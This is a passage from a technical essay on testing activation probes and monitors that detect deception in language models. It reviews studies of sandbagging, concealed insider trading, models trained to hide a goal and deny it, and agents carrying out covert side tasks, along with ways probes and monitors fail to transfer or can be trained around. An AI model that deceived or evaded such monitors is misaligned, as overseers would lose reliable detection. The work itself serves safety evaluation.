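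Extra negatives make the AUROC estimate slightly more precise, because AUROC depends on both classes. For a probe no better than chance, tested on 20 positives, the standard error of AUROC falls from 0.080 with 40 negatives to 0.065 with an unlimited number. Reducing it further requires more positives. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, the developer would need to test the probe on at least 29 independent positives and miss none.

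## Whether these methods can validate detectors of unsafe model behaviour

Nested cross-validation gives the developer a fair estimate of how well her probe will work on new transcripts, provided that four assumptions hold:

1. The new transcripts resemble the labelled ones, as if both came from the same source.
2. Her groups are independent, so a held-out scenario really is new to the probe.
3. Her labels are correct.
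4. The model does not change its behaviour in response to the detector.

Cross-validation can't reveal a problem that all the folds share, such as every example of deception being staged. Developers can check for such problems only with other data, as several recent studies of probes have done.

### A sound score that did not transfer

*The Confidence Manifold* reports similar nested and ordinary cross-validation scores for probes that distinguish correct from incorrect quiz answers, on the language models Qwen2-7B and GPT-2-Large. The comparison doesn't measure selection optimism, because the ordinary scores came from probes fixed at eight dimensions, and that number wasn't chosen for scoring highest in this comparison. The difference shows only whether tuning the number of dimensions works better than using eight. On GPT-2-Large, tuning raised the AUROC by 0.026, and the paper takes this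 as a sign that ordinary cross-validation is conservative. A simpler explanation is that eight was a poor choice for this model. In a separate sweep, five dimensions scored 0.769 and eight scored 0.741.

A proper test would compare the nested score with the highest flat score from the same search. The sweep allows a rough version of this test. At eight dimensions, the sweep's scores are 0.020 lower than those in the nested comparison for both models. Adding 0.020 to the sweep's highest scores to correct for this gives 0.916 for Qwen2-7B and 0.811 for GPT-2-Large, which are 0.011 and 0.023 above the nested scores. We would expect selection optimism to produce differences in this direction, but the scores varied between folds by more than these differences.

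According to the main text, the inner loop also chose the layer, but the protocol lists only numbers of dimensions. The discrepancy matters little here. With 817 correct and 817 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.008, so even the best of 28 equally good, independent layers would score only about 0.016 too high.

Testing the probes on other datasets made a much larger difference:

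| Model | Same dataset | New datasets, after training on one | New datasets, after training on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |

Probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on new ones. Joint training on several datasets brought scores back up to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five newer models, but barely improved them for GPT-2-Large.

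The averages leave out a fifth dataset, HaluEval, because its format is too different. Probes trained on the original dataset scored 0.18 to 0.47 on it, although probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. A developer can't exclude deployment data just for having an unfamiliar format. The researchers also gave the models prewritten answers to read, so even the scores after joint training don't show how well a probe would monitor text that a model writes itself.

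### Careful selection on the wrong data

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose their layers without using the external test data. They gave Llama-3.1-8B each of 306 true facts twice, once with a system prompt describing the assistant as honest and once with one describing it as deceptive. They chose a layer by cross-validation on the training facts, keeping both versions of each fact in the same fold. Layer 12 had an AUROC of 1.000, and every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996.

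Three of their five probes also scored 1.000 on held-out facts. They then tested the probes on two outside datasets. The best score was 0.992 on AI Liar (54 examples) but only 0.706 on Roleplaying (742 examples). In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt. In Roleplaying, the two versions share a scenario and differ in the answer. A perfect cross-validated score therefore predicted performance well on a similar dataset but not on a different kind of deception.

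The results were less extreme for the other two behaviours they studied. For high-stakes conversations, the best AUROC fell from 0.996 on held-out data to 0.774 on an outside set, and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) it fell from 0.976 to 0.879. The sycophancy figure may be less impressive than it looks. A sycophantic reply agrees with a user's false claim, but 29% of the candid replies in training also agreed with the user, because the user was right. At that rate, a probe that detected only agreement would have an AUROC of about 0.855. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

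A probe can transfer badly even if the activations contain the right information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on the Roleplaying data and tested it on three other datasets, two about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. They compared it with probes trained and cross-validated on each test dataset:

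| Test dataset | Probe trained on Roleplaying | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars then used labels from the test datasets to choose which activation directions the Roleplaying probe could use. With 8 to 15 directions, it reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. They call this an upper bound, because a developer facing a new kind of deception would not have those labels. They also had a language model pick the directions that looked most general, without using those labels. That raised the probe's AUROC to 0.881 for the reports but only to 0.662 for sandbagging.

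A few labelled cases from deployment could therefore help the developer choose a better probe, but she could not then use them as a held-out test set.

### One probe or several

The developer's grid covers layers and penalty strengths, but other choices may matter more. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to distinguish activations under an honest instruction from those under a deceptive one. They varied the wording of the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens the probe read. The wording accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance on other deception data, while the layer accounted for 2.7%. They compared only three layers, so a wider search might find larger differences. Even so, a developer who searches 30 layers with one pair of instructions could miss the larger effect of the wording.

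They also tested whether one probe could detect every kind of deception. Across ten datasets, a probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. They chose that alternative using 150 examples that they did not reuse for testing, although the examples came from three of the ten datasets.

Choosing a different probe for each dataset raised the average by 0.108, to 0.797. This average is optimistic because it uses the highest-scoring probe on each dataset, with the same data used to choose the probe and to score it. Natarajan and colleagues also split each dataset in half and chose a probe on one half. The chosen probe also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Some of the advantage is therefore real, but these ranks don't show how much of the 0.108 would remain. The chosen probe's AUROC on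 the other half would have shown this.

They also generated a test set for each of 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for that kind of deception beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 test sets. If the two were equally good, a result this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. This gives some support for using specialised probes if the developer knows what kind of deception to expect.

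Probes trained on each of the ten datasets scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples from the same dataset in nine cases. Cross-validation on any of those nine datasets would have made the problem look nearly solved.

### A change of style and a change of layer

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary test data for four sizes of the Gemma 3 model. The paper then tests the probes on responses in eight styles, including pirate speech, slang and formal academic prose. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly below chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model. The paper suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which removes the surface cues the probes had learned.

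Adding four of the styles to the training data appeared to solve the problem. On the other four styles, the largest model's probe scored 0.983. But the layer had also changed between the two experiments, from 27 to 34:

| Training data | Layer | Average AUROC on the same four styles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | 27 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary responses | 34 | 0.921 |
| Ordinary responses and four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

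Most of the improvement came with the change of layer, and training on varied styles added 0.062 at the new layer. According to the paper, the layer changed because the researchers selected it again during the training on varied styles. The extra styles may therefore have helped them find a better layer as well as improving the probe.

Probes on both layers separated ordinary responses almost perfectly, so nested cross-validation on those responses would have given the developer no reason to prefer one layer to the other. Yet one probe failed completely when the style changed. She could generate some transcripts in other styles and include them in the search, as long as she keeps different styles for the final test.

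### Learning from few positives and testing with few

Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on as few as one to ten positives. They wanted to know whether extra negatives help, so they compared training sets with equal numbers of each class to sets with many more negatives. The larger sets had 1,750 ordinary emails for spam detection and 340 honest answers for the honesty benchmark. They repeated each test with ten random arrangements of the data. For the five probe designs with the highest AUROC, extra negatives had these average effects:

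| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, new source | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam, new source | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A developer with very few positives should probably train on all the ordinary transcripts she has, but the benefit of doing so did not clearly carry over to transcripts from a new source, where recall fell.

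Tyagi and Heimersheim tuned the probes' settings in a separate experiment, using positives that they did not count among the one to ten used for training. Their test sets also contained many additional positives. The study therefore shows that a probe can learn from a handful of positives, but not that a developer can validate it with so few.

The same applies to learning curves from larger datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a logistic-regression probe on Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.785 with 25 labelled answers, 0.825 with 50 and 0.894 with 400. The researchers could draw that curve because they had hundreds of other labelled questions for testing.

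Synthetic positives can help with training. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a language model to write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing the number tenfold or twentyfold made performance worse, especially when they started with very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were very similar, so the probes may have learned the generator's style.

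Synthetic examples can also break the independence between folds. The study gave its generator all the real positives in the training set, which caused no leak because the test data were separate. But if the developer gave a generator all 20 of her deceptive transcripts before making her folds, every synthetic transcript could contain information from every fold, and no grouping could separate them afterwards. She has to generate new examples separately within each training set and test only on real ones.

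Tyagi and Heimersheim raise a further problem for more advanced systems. If only a misaligned model could produce examples of its own misbehaviour, nobody could easily check whether those examples were realistic or varied.

### What the labels stand for

Random labelling errors usually make a good probe look worse than it is. Suppose a share *a* of the labelled positives are really negative, and a share *b* of the labelled negatives are really positive. If the errors are unrelated to the activations, then on average

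measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If four of the developer's 20 deceptive transcripts were really honest mistakes, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score about 0.82.

Systematic labelling errors can have the opposite effect, because the probe can learn whatever determined the labels. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no deception, because the model gave the correct answer despite an instruction to lie. A probe that detected every real lie but could not tell those correct answers from honest ones would score only about 0.80 to 0.86 against these labels. The actual probes scored at least 0.998, which suggests they were detecting something other than successful lies.

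The paper supports this with a direct test. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 for examples in which the model lied and 0.999 for those in which it gave the correct answer. The probe was apparently detecting that the model had received a deceptive instruction. It could help find models operating under such instructions, but these results are poor evidence that it would catch a model that deceives without being told to.

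Labelling transcripts by hand avoids that shortcut, but the right label depends on what the model believed and intended, a problem Smith, Chughtai and Nanda described in 2025. The developer should write down her evidence for each label before she sees any probe scores. If two people label the transcripts separately, she can also see how often they disagree, though they might share a mistaken idea of what the model believed.

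Removing ambiguous cases makes the labels more reliable but the test less realistic. Yoo and Skapars left out responses that their labelling model marked as ambiguous. A monitor in use has to score such responses too, so an AUROC calculated only from clear cases will probably overstate its performance in deployment. The developer could report two scores, one for the clear cases alone and one that also includes the ambiguous cases, labelled with her best guess.

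The last difficulty is that most examples of deception are staged. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* says that existing benchmarks for deception probes use system prompts to make models behave honestly or deceptively. It also reports that a planned sandbagging dataset failed because the models rarely complied with instructions to do badly. One detector described earlier was nearly perfect on lies a model was instructed to tell but hardly worked on unprompted lies, and testing it only on staged examples would not have revealed this, even if the labels were correct.

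### More labels for a narrower question

Another approach is to choose a behaviour that is easier to label and collect far more examples. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) set aside deceptive intent and looked for statements that the model believes to be false. Its training data mostly contain falsehoods that can be identified from the transcript, such as an assistant misreporting the result of an earlier step. This makes labelling much easier, but it leaves out misleading statements that are true.

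The resulting FIBS dataset has 163,016 transcripts, split evenly between the two classes. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of the labels (0.74%) are wrong. They compared the labels with the judgements of another language model, Claude Fable 5, so the estimate could miss errors that the judge and the labels share.

The 163,016 transcripts come from 28 families, and about three quarters are existing dataset examples with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" One original conversation can therefore produce several transcripts, so the transcripts are not independent. Cross-validation on randomly split rows would mostly test the probe on kinds of conversation that were in its training data.

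Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two collections of agent tasks that were not in the training data. In both, an AI agent worked on a harmless main task and, in some runs, also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agents' actions as text. At a 1% false-positive rate, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's harmful steps than a text monitor did.

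This is good evidence that probes trained on varied data can work in a new setting, but the comparison has weaknesses. The probes read the model's activations after a follow-up question, and the researchers tried three versions of that question. They used a more specific version on BashArena because the others caused false alarms in its long episodes. On SHADE-Arena, the choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.06 for the larger Qwen models. The probes' lead in AUROC was 0.010 on one collection and 0.004 on the other, so choosing the best combination of question and probe could explain much of that lead, but it is less likely to explain a 25-point difference in recall.

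They also set each detector's threshold using the negative steps in the test data. This makes the comparison fair by giving every detector the same false-positive rate, but it doesn't show what rate a threshold chosen beforehand would produce. The rate is also per step, so if false alarms were independent, an honest episode with 50 steps would have a 39% chance of triggering at least one.

The reported intervals may be too narrow because the researchers calculated them by resampling episodes, and SHADE-Arena's 700 episodes come from only 14 scenarios, about 50 from each. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, the 700 episodes would predict performance on new scenarios only as precisely as about 65 independent episodes.

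Results on SHADE-Arena kept improving as training data was added, up to the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. Each smaller set drew equally from all 28 families, so this shows the value of adding more examples of the same kinds, but not how much new kinds would help.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. They used eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, but 0.63 for the worst. As a simple baseline, they asked the model whether it had told the truth and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. This did about as well as the probe on a typical model.

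One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, it is debatable whether those denials are lies, and the developer would have to decide that before calculating recall. Either way, a test on business conversations would not have predicted the result for free users.

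Companies that build large models face the same questions when they measure their own monitors' errors. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the leading monitors as systems that read text, and cite OpenAI's practice of reviewing both an agent's actions and its written reasoning. They recommend adding probes for potentially risky models because probes cost much less to run, but warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. An error rate for either kind of monitor is useful only if readers also know where the test cases came from, what their labels were based on and how the threshold was set.

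Even a sound estimate of a detector's error rate can go out of date, because training a model against the detector, or choosing between models by their detector scores, can favour misbehaviour that the detector misses. The detector also needs retesting on each new model, because the model's activations may be different. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe trained on GPT-2 scored 0.59 on the next larger GPT-2 model, and one trained on the larger model scored 0.50 on the smaller.

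### Which claims need another test

With 60 transcripts and a carefully nested search, the developer can make some useful claims. Others need data that she does not yet have.

| Claim | What the nested study shows | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| The training procedure finds a real signal in scenarios like these 15 | Supports it if the score is clearly above chance | A permutation test that repeats the whole search |
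| The probe ranks new transcripts well in similar scenarios | Gives an estimate with a wide margin of error | More positives, mainly from new scenarios |
| The probe works in other styles and formats | Nothing, unless the outer folds held them out | Transcripts in styles or from datasets that played no part in training or selection |
| The probe detects deception and not the instruction to deceive | Nothing | Honest transcripts with similar instructions, and deceptive ones without them |
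| The probe catches unprompted deception | Nothing, if the positives were staged | Verified real cases, scored after fixing the probe and threshold |
| The alarm will be accurate enough to use | Little, since the class balance and threshold may not match deployment | A trial on ordinary traffic at a fixed threshold, with people checking the flagged transcripts and a sample of the rest |
| The probe will work on the next version of the model | Nothing | A new test on that version |

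The test on unprompted deception is the hardest to arrange, but the developer can start with very few cases. Suppose she finds five and the probe catches only two. If its true recall were 90%, it would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so this would be strong evidence that the probe works less well than she had hoped. If it catches all five, she learns less, because the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall still runs from 48% to 100%.
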